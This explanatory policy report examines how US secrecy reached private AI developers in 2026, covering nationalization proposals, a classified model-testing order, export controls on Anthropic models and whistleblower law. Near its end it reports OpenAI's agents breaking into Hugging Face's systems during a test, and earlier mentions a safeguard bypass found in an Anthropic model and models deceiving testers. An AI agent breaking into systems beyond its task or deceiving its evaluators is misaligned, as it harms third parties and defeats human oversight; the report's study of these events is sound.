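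Aschenbrenner doesn't want the government to hide its AI project from Congress the way the army hid the atomic bomb, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. He says he is mostly predicting such a project, though he also calls it the only sane option. Fortune (2025) reported that he has since started a $1.5 billion hedge fund, so he probably has money at stake in how AI develops.

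That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed a similar idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a top-priority rating that would make suppliers fill the programme's orders first. It didn't mention state ownership, clearances or classification in the recommendation. The companies would apparently keep their models, but officials could classify work done under the contracts.

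A president might be able to create a single project without new legislation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The president could perhaps use it to make companies accept government contracts and to send the project so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model.

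### Private companies under closer control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, considers a sudden takeover unlikely and expects state control to grow in stages. Companies would first report on their models and let officials test them. Later they would need permission for certain releases, and then they would develop some models inside classified programmes and secure facilities. The government would consider seizing a company only if these measures failed or there was a crisis.

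People call this process soft nationalization. Shareholders would still own the companies, and only staff who worked on the classified programmes or handled classified test results would need security clearances. The amount of secret work would depend on how far the process went.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes much more secrecy but would leave the companies in private hands. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of riskier models would have to disclose safety evaluations, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. Staff working on the most dangerous models would need security clearances, and a new classification system would treat those models and the methods of building them as state secrets. The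 existing presidential order on classification doesn't cover private research, so this would probably require a law resembling the Atomic Energy Act.

### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public investment fund. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan writes in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump said he would look into public stakes too, and that the government had already taken 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts stakes like these as nationalization that has already begun.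 They give the government money and sometimes votes, but don't by themselves require employees to hold security clearances.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that a few very rich men shouldn't control it. He also complains that the public can't see inside the companies and has to guess whether their researchers' warnings about extinction are sincere or a sales pitch.

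State ownership would fix that only if the government let people look. Nationalization doesn't by itself require security clearances or classification, but officials who agreed that AI was a weapon of mass destruction would have an obvious argument for both.

### Why nationalization became a practical question in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon got into a dispute with Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models for classified work. Anthropic accepted lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier vetoing lawful uses. This was a reasonable objection, since voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. But the company was able to refuse, and a single state project would leave no independent supplier that could.

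Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, later said on a podcast that the Pentagon appeared to be ending its Anthropic contracts, perhaps entirely by the end of the year, while other agencies kept using Anthropic. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, had reportedly respected Anthropic's two limits. Ball works for OpenAI, a competitor, and Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* reports his remarks second-hand.

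Company leaders were openly discussing nationalization by March. Futurism reported that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, predicted it would happen if Silicon Valley took people's office jobs while refusing to help the military. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely on the current course.

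In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon also asked for $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for giving its staff access to frontier models. It could spend much of that money on models that companies own, even though "sovereign" suggests state control.

### The case for secrecy

A trained model's weights are a file, so a thief who copies them gets the result of all the developer's spending on training. The developer can't take the copy back. Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably couldn't protect its weights if stealing them became Chinese intelligence's top priority. Theft would also undo the developer's safety work, because the thief could run the model without the same precautions. A company that found a serious fault might want to pause for a few months to fix it, but that is much harder to justify if a rival has just caught up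 by stealing its weights.

The advisory firm Gladstone AI claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of America's frontier developers. Gladstone published a redacted version, so outsiders can't properly check this claim. The general threat is real, though. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national with plotting to steal AI technology from Google. Arnold cites the report's findings that certain attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and that hackers could reconstruct the design of a small model from the electricity its hardware used.

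Some models are dangerous even if nobody steals them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software, and shared it only with selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht points out that anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards out of it. Companies that keep their weights private can only promise that misuse is unlikely or would take time, and he doubts that intelligence officials will accept that.

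These are strong reasons to guard weights, some training methods and instructions for working attacks, but much weaker reasons to hide everything a developer learns. A foreign spy could build very little from knowing only that a model deceives its testers. Arnold's rules for medium-risk models would allow for this difference by having developers publish safety evaluations while keeping the weights secret.

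### The case against a single project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would attack an American crash programme. All three had links to the industry. Hendrycks advised the AI company xAI, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

They reason that China would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, the United States could dictate terms, and if the Americans lost control of their superintelligence, it would threaten everybody. China might therefore blackmail insiders, corrupt the training data, attack nearby power plants or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Satellites would easily find the site. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still do damage.

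The same reasoning applies to a private company on the verge of superintelligence, because China would be just as frightened of it. The objection is therefore mainly to racing openly for dominance, and less to state control. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept some secrecy, and want governments to help protect model weights. But they also want rivals to have some view into each other's data centres, and a highly secret project would make that kind of reassurance difficult.

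Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are more worried about the power such a project would have at home. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they conclude that merging Western development into one project is "probably net bad", though they stress their uncertainty. They expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and can't tell which effect would be larger.

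Their main concern is that a single project would remove competing companies, which have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice. Few independent experts could then notice if somebody had secretly trained the most powerful model to obey him personally. Officials could write rules against this but later drop them. Forethought returned to the danger in April 2025 with *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Hadshar, Davidson and Lukas Finnveden.

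Aschenbrenner answers that a private chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup too, and that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. This is a serious argument, since AI companies' arrangements for controlling their leaders are new and mostly untested. But it depends on overseers who can see what the project is doing and can't easily be dismissed, and Trump's dismissals of inspectors general make such oversight harder to count on.

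Ball warns about a smaller step, the classified model testing that Trump ordered in June 2026. He fears that if intelligence agencies run the tests, they will end up deciding who may use the best models, with "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties. He believes, though this is not an official count, that about 15 people are improvising the government's AI policy. Ball's employer, OpenAI, earns money by selling access widely, so it would benefit if people listened to him. But the Pentagon has a conflict of interest regardless of who points it out, because it is a large customer for AI and might also judge it.

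Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control. Leicht thinks the government will increase its control anyway, because the companies depend on its goodwill and the government depends on them for growth and military advantage. He favors dividing the new powers among intelligence and civilian agencies, the president and Congress, and outside bodies.

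### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

The army could keep the existence of the bomb project secret because nobody outside it was using atomic bombs. Millions of people already use AI models, so a state project could at most hide particular models, methods and test results. Those could still be deep secrets in Pozen's sense, since the public might have no idea that a more capable model existed.

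AI development is also privately funded. Groves could rely on hidden army funds, whereas AI developers have investors, customers and contracts with cloud companies. The Cairo Review expects a takeover to raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks, which would be hard to do if those risks were classified.

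A government AI project would face a staffing problem similar to the Manhattan Project's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a large fraction of the top researchers in an American project would necessarily be Chinese nationals, and the government normally gives clearances only to citizens. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign-born scientists, including Fermi, Szilard and Teller, and its managers took the risk because they needed them. One of the foreigners, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy. Unlike most wartime physicists, AI researchers can quit and join a competitor, possibly abroad.

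The biggest difference may be how long secrecy would help. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the Trinity test, even with spies inside the project. Leicht expects today's most dangerous capabilities to eventually appear in freely available models that run on ordinary hardware. If that takes a year or two, secrecy could give defenders time to repair software, but it wouldn't give the United States a lasting monopoly.

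*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers electricity as a better comparison for AI. Armies can't do without electricity, yet governments mostly buy it from private suppliers. The comparison works well for ordinary AI products but less well for a model that can break into computer networks by itself, because such a model is closer to a weapon than a power station is.

### Which plans would make AI research secret

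A government contract or a new secrecy law from Congress would do more to make a company's AI research secret than a change of ownership would.

| Plan | Would it bring broad classification? |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's joint project | Yes. The main research would take place inside a classified programme. |
| The commission's contracts | Possibly. The commission didn't ask for it, but officials could classify the contracted work. |
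| Arnold's rules | Yes for the most dangerous models, and only for weights and algorithms in the middle group. |
| Soft nationalization | Little while companies only report on their models, and much more once they build models in classified programmes. |
| Sanders's half-ownership | No, unless officials used the government's votes to claim control of the research. |
| Ackerman's nationalization | Not necessarily. It would depend on which agency ran the companies. |

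Sanders's plan might turn a company's research into government information, because the presidential order doesn't define government "control" of information, and half the votes and half the board seats might be enough. Congress could settle the question by stating in the bill that public shares don't have this effect. A nationalization law would need a similar clause, because a company the state owned outright would produce government information every day.

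## How US secrecy reached private AI developers in 2026

In 2026, the US government extended secrecy to private AI developers without taking over a company or waiting for Congress to pass a secrecy law. President Trump signed a short executive order on testing AI models, officials wrote rules for the tests but refused to publish them, and the Commerce Department restricted access to two models by letter.

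### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government networks and defending services such as rural hospitals and community banks. An early draft would have made testing AI models compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version makes testing voluntary and allows 30 days.

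Under Section 3(a), agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Read literally, the clause only lets the director set this threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as also giving the director the final decision on whether each model is covered, which is probably how it works in practice.

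The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived the people testing it, wouldn't be covered on those grounds alone.

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But people normally need a clearance to receive a classified assessment, so some of a model's own developers may never learn how it scored, as Hickok points out.

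Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are building is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences

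The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The requirements for government access include confidentiality, "insider-risk" and nondisclosure, but the order doesn't specify who is bound by them. The most natural reading is that the requirements protect a company's secrets from leaks by government staff, but officials could also use them to ask a company not to discuss what the tests found.

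Section 3(c) says the section does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out. Under Section 5, the order gives nobody a right to sue the government, so a developer that thought officials had treated it unfairly would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

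The order doesn't classify a company's own research. If an engineer at an AI company finds in internal tests that a model can break into a bank, the company owns the finding, and the engineer's main legal worry is a confidentiality agreement. If the same engineer has a clearance and reads the NSA's result, disclosing that result could be a crime. An engineer who knew both results would have to be very careful about giving a warning, even one based only on the company's tests.

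### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

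On 4 August, the White House discussed the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials had mostly left smaller companies and open-source developers out of these discussions.

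Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. By these accounts, it covers state-of-the-art models that have private weights and present national security risks. One of Nolan's sources said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from across the administration will review them.

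During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log who uses them. Nolan also cites a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the company's safety researchers could lose some access to a model in the weeks before its release, when their findings might still change the decision to release it. But the phrase is second-hand and could conceivably refer to government employees.

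Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson said that just because things are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's report on the lawsuit, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

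The White House science office quickly released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus learned little from them beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

On 30 October the government answered a narrower version of the request by withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, and no larger outlet seems to have covered the government's list of these records, so the details need some caution. The list reportedly includes:

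- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from May, which also covers the government's legal authority
- 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although officials had said in August that it wasn't classified. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a classified passage about thresholds in the seven pages, or a decision to classify the document after Protect Democracy asked for it, which the rules allow. A judge could examine whether the classification was proper, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it.

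The government also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the exemption for confidential advice within government. It withheld the messages about trusted partners partly as confidential business information. An agency can withhold unclassified documents on any of these three grounds, so Protect Democracy could win the argument about classification and still not get the framework.

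The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it for Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions*, and it appears to have been unpublished still in early December.

### The argument about publishing it

Many of the critics accept that the government should test these models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls a security review before release reasonable in principle, but she wants companies to know in advance which capabilities will trigger a review, how long it can last and how to appeal. She notes that export rules have set public technical limits for decades, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret.

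A similar limit is harder to find for AI. An earlier federal rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A developer can measure that before training starts, but De Mooy points out that further training or more efficient methods can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. She would use a published number only to decide which models need a closer look.

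Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the GAO, Congress's investigative office. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that EU officials can also demand access to an AI model, but under a published law that sets out their powers.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes government control of AI, also complained about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

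A defence of the secrecy in Semafor argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so officials aren't hiding a proper safety standard. On this view, the review mainly gives the government an early look at what is coming. That could help with cyberattack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. Even Hickok accepts that secret benchmarks stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hiding the test questions also prevents developers from training a model to pass them.

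These are good reasons to keep the tests and some of the results secret, but they don't explain why the public can't know how long a review may last or whether a company can appeal. If Semafor is right about the purpose of the review, the public also needs to know that a model can go through it without anyone showing that it is safe.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", as RUSI quotes it. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier.

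The letter followed a warning from Amazon. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials after one of the company's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on sale for months.

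Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

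Anthropic keeps its models on computers it owns or rents. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers, but never the weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely in this way isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The letter nevertheless treated remote use as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators thought the department lacked it.

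The deemed-export rule, which covers technology shared with foreigners inside the United States, meant that the order also applied within Anthropic's offices. A foreign engineer in California needed a licence to use a model even if he or she had helped build it.

The order did not restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and it turned the models off for everyone. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. One customer that lost the models overnight, an American legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

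Congress has exempted export decisions from the law that courts normally use to review agency actions, so a challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The customer argued that the order exceeded the department's authority, and the three earlier opinions on remote access would help that argument.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. He wrote in a letter that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. He didn't mention Fable 5 in the letter. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By De Mooy's count the shutdown lasted nineteen days, so it would have ended around the end of June.

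OpenAI avoided an order of this kind. It showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launch. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The limited release lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI described it as a short-term step towards broader availability.

The Commerce Department did not classify anything about Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so an American employee of Anthropic could still have told a newspaper that the models were dangerous without breaking the secrecy laws. But the order restricted who could examine them. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff couldn't legally use Mythos 5 without a licence, and outside researchers couldn't use it because of the shutdown. After 26 June, the organisations on Lutnick's list could test it, but academics who weren't on the list still couldn't.

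This made Anthropic's reply to Amazon hard to check. Outsiders could try the technique on the older models, but they couldn't find out whether it did more damage with Fable 5. The flaw had become known because someone outside Anthropic could use the model.

The government had a reason to act, since a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. But the order applied to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those legal grounds so broadly.

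### Classified contracts

A government contract can put part of a company's work under the secrecy rules without any new law. The company first needs a facility clearance, a finding that it can be trusted with classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Officials then check whether foreigners own or influence the company, and its most senior managers need personal clearances.

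Each classified contract comes with instructions on what the contractor must keep secret. On Pentagon contracts, the standard form also requires the contractor to get approval before publicly releasing any information about the contract, even if it is unclassified. A company that breaks the rules can lose its facility clearance and therefore its classified business. Employees face the usual penalties for leaks.

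Anthropic was already supplying Claude for classified work before its dispute with the Pentagon. An engineer who saw a model ignore its instructions on a secret military network probably couldn't describe the incident publicly. The classification rules wouldn't apply if a colleague saw the same fault in the version that ordinary customers use. Secrecy under these contracts therefore doesn't cover everything a company does, but it can hide failures where they might do the most harm.

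### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president compel a company that refuses to cooperate to put a government order ahead of its other customers' orders, and to hand over information he needs for national defence. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

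A person who deliberately disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. De Mooy mentions that the government could use the act to force companies into the supposedly voluntary review. It is much less clear whether a president could use it to make a company hand over its weights or build a model it doesn't want to, and no court seems to have decided. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

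The Defense Production Act doesn't itself make information classified. But if the government uses it to compel a company to accept a contract, officials can classify the information the company then produces for the government. The act also lets the government keep the information it collects confidential. A report that a model had failed a safety test could therefore go to officials and no one else.

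### The June memorandum and the Super Intelligence Force

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service summarises it as an instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Trump also directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology. This help could include joint testing and research.

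Better protection against theft would address one of the strongest arguments for secrecy, and it needn't restrict what employees say about a model's dangers. But joint research would expose more of a company's staff to classified material, and some of the results might be government information from the start.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump has told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The other members he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

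Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. The group will also review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, according to a summary of its charter in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

Clayton's job doesn't mean the task force will work in secret. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, promised to publish a guide to the laws that apply to AI companies within "the next week or two". It is unclear whether the group has published it.

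There is still reason to worry. Intelligence agencies had been seeking a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The public may also struggle to get the group's records, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover White House bodies that only advise the president.

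The Commerce Department's civilian testing centre used to publish reports on AI models, but the administration reportedly told it to stop days after the June order. By November it had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some people think closer ties to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

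Officials stopped publishing the centre's reports, apparently without classifying them. Stopping publication needs no legal authority and leaves outsiders with little to challenge in court.

The government has asked companies to arrange some checks of their own. On 3 December, members of the task force met companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

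### The legal routes compared

The table compares the 2026 measures with the older secrecy laws. Most of them bind the company or its staff, but not journalists. The clearest exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which applies to anyone.

| Route | What triggers it | Who is bound | Maximum penalty | Court review | Is an outside journalist bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, including classified contracts | The government owns, produces or controls the information, or a contractor produces it for the government | Officials, contractors and their cleared staff | Dismissal and loss of clearance; prison under other laws | Possible in records lawsuits; very limited for clearances | No |
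| Nondisclosure and prepublication agreements | Signing one to get access to secrets | The person who signed, often for life | Loss of earnings from the publication | Yes, in a civil court | No |
| Espionage Act | Passing on or keeping national defence information | Anyone, on its wording | Ten years for each offence | Criminal trial, without a public-interest defence | Possibly; the Supreme Court hasn't settled it |
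| Review under Executive Order 14409 | A developer agrees to take part | Participants, on unpublished terms | None in the order | The order creates no right to sue | No |
| Export controls | A rule or letter covers the model or technology | Anyone who exports it or shares it with a foreigner | 20 years and a $1 million fine | Mostly limited to constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers | Usually not for publishing; possibly for giving unpublished technical files to a foreigner |
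| Defense Production Act | The president demands priority or information | The company that receives the demand | One year and a $10,000 fine | Limited | Generally no |
| Atomic Energy Act | The information concerns nuclear weapons or materials | Anyone | Life, if the person meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Criminal trial; the government can also seek an injunction | Yes |
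| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency objects to publishing a patent application | The inventor, and others who know of the secrecy order | Two years | Criminal trial; the inventor can also sue for compensation | On its wording, yes, if the journalist knows of the order |

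## What secrecy would do to today's warnings about AI

Most public warnings about AI models come from people who didn't need a security clearance to learn what they know. They can speak because private companies built the models and the government hasn't classified the companies' own research. How many of these warnings the public would still hear under government secrecy depends on whether it covered only government tests, a company's development work under contract, or a whole state-run project.

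### Where warnings come from now

The public hears about dangerous AI behaviour in six main ways:

- AI companies publish safety reports on their models, and sometimes on accidents.
- Outside evaluators test models and examine companies' records. METR, a nonprofit that does this, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.
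- Employees speak out, sometimes after resigning.
- Journalists publish what companies and governments haven't announced.
- Victims describe what a model did to them.
- State and European laws require companies to disclose some risks and incidents.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

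In June 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law based on the three state laws. It would let companies redact their public reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology objects that these categories are "broad enough to absorb almost anything" (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). She adds that the proposed auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not whether it had left something out of the report.

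Many important facts about AI companies are not covered by any disclosure rule. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, looked at what the public would need to know about companies using AI to automate AI research. They found that companies could keep the vast majority of this information secret.

### What protects employees who speak

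Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous AI model may be legal. The table lists the main AI-specific protections as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | In force since January 2026 |
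| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or the employer | Not passed |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public if they fail to act or the danger is imminent | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

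SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrow. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who comes across a problem while maintaining servers may not count as someone whose job is to manage such risks. The act also doesn't protect employees who go to a newspaper.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It doesn't appear to have passed since, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress acts.

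None of these laws lets anyone give classified information to a person without clearance. The EU directive explicitly leaves the rules on classified information unchanged.

### Three degrees of secrecy

The table compares three conditions. In the first, the government classifies only its own tests of AI models. In the second, it also signs a contract that classifies a company's development of a model. In the third, the state runs frontier development as a classified project. "Law" marks what existing rules settle, and "inference" marks a judgment about what would probably happen.

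| Channel | Classified tests only | Classified development contract | State-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety reports | Law: the company can publish its own results, but not the government's. | Law: it can't publish classified results. Inference: reports on its other models continue. | Inference: officials decide whether the public gets a report. |
| Outside evaluators | Law: they can publish tests of models they can use, but need clearance to see the government's results. | Law: they need clearance to examine the classified work. | Inference: only evaluators chosen by the government see the best models. |
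| Employees | Law: they can't repeat the classified results, but keep today's rights over other information. | Law: they can take classified concerns only to authorized people. | Law: the same rule applies. Inference: it covers nearly all the researchers. |
| Journalists | Law: sources who leak the results risk prison. | Law: the same risk extends to sources on the contract. | Inference: very few people can safely confirm a story. |
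| Victims | Law: they can describe what happened to them. | Law: they still can. Inference: they may not learn whose model did it. | Law: they still can. Inference: the government may press them not to. |
| State and EU duties | Law: companies still have to meet them. | Law: California lets companies redact published documents for national security. | Law: states can't regulate a federal agency without Congress's consent, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. |

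A contract's effect would depend heavily on which stage of development it covered. A contract that covered only a military version would leave employees free to discuss the civilian one. But companies can build several products from one underlying model. If the contract classified that model's original training, a researcher who found the cause of a fault there might not be allowed to explain it to the millions of people using the civilian product. Outsiders could notice the fault, but they would have to work out the cause themselves.

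### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test by OpenAI, the company's agents (AI models that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent broke into its systems. It doesn't know which model was responsible. |
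| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network. Staff don't yet connect it with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed account. |
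| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the agents' earlier activity at a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish theirs. |

The first entry comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the dates from 17 to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, but readers still didn't know whose agent it was.

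The public therefore learned of the break-in three days after it ended, and learned of OpenAI's part in it one day after OpenAI did. The *Lucky Dragon* story, the fastest disclosure among the older cases, took about two weeks.

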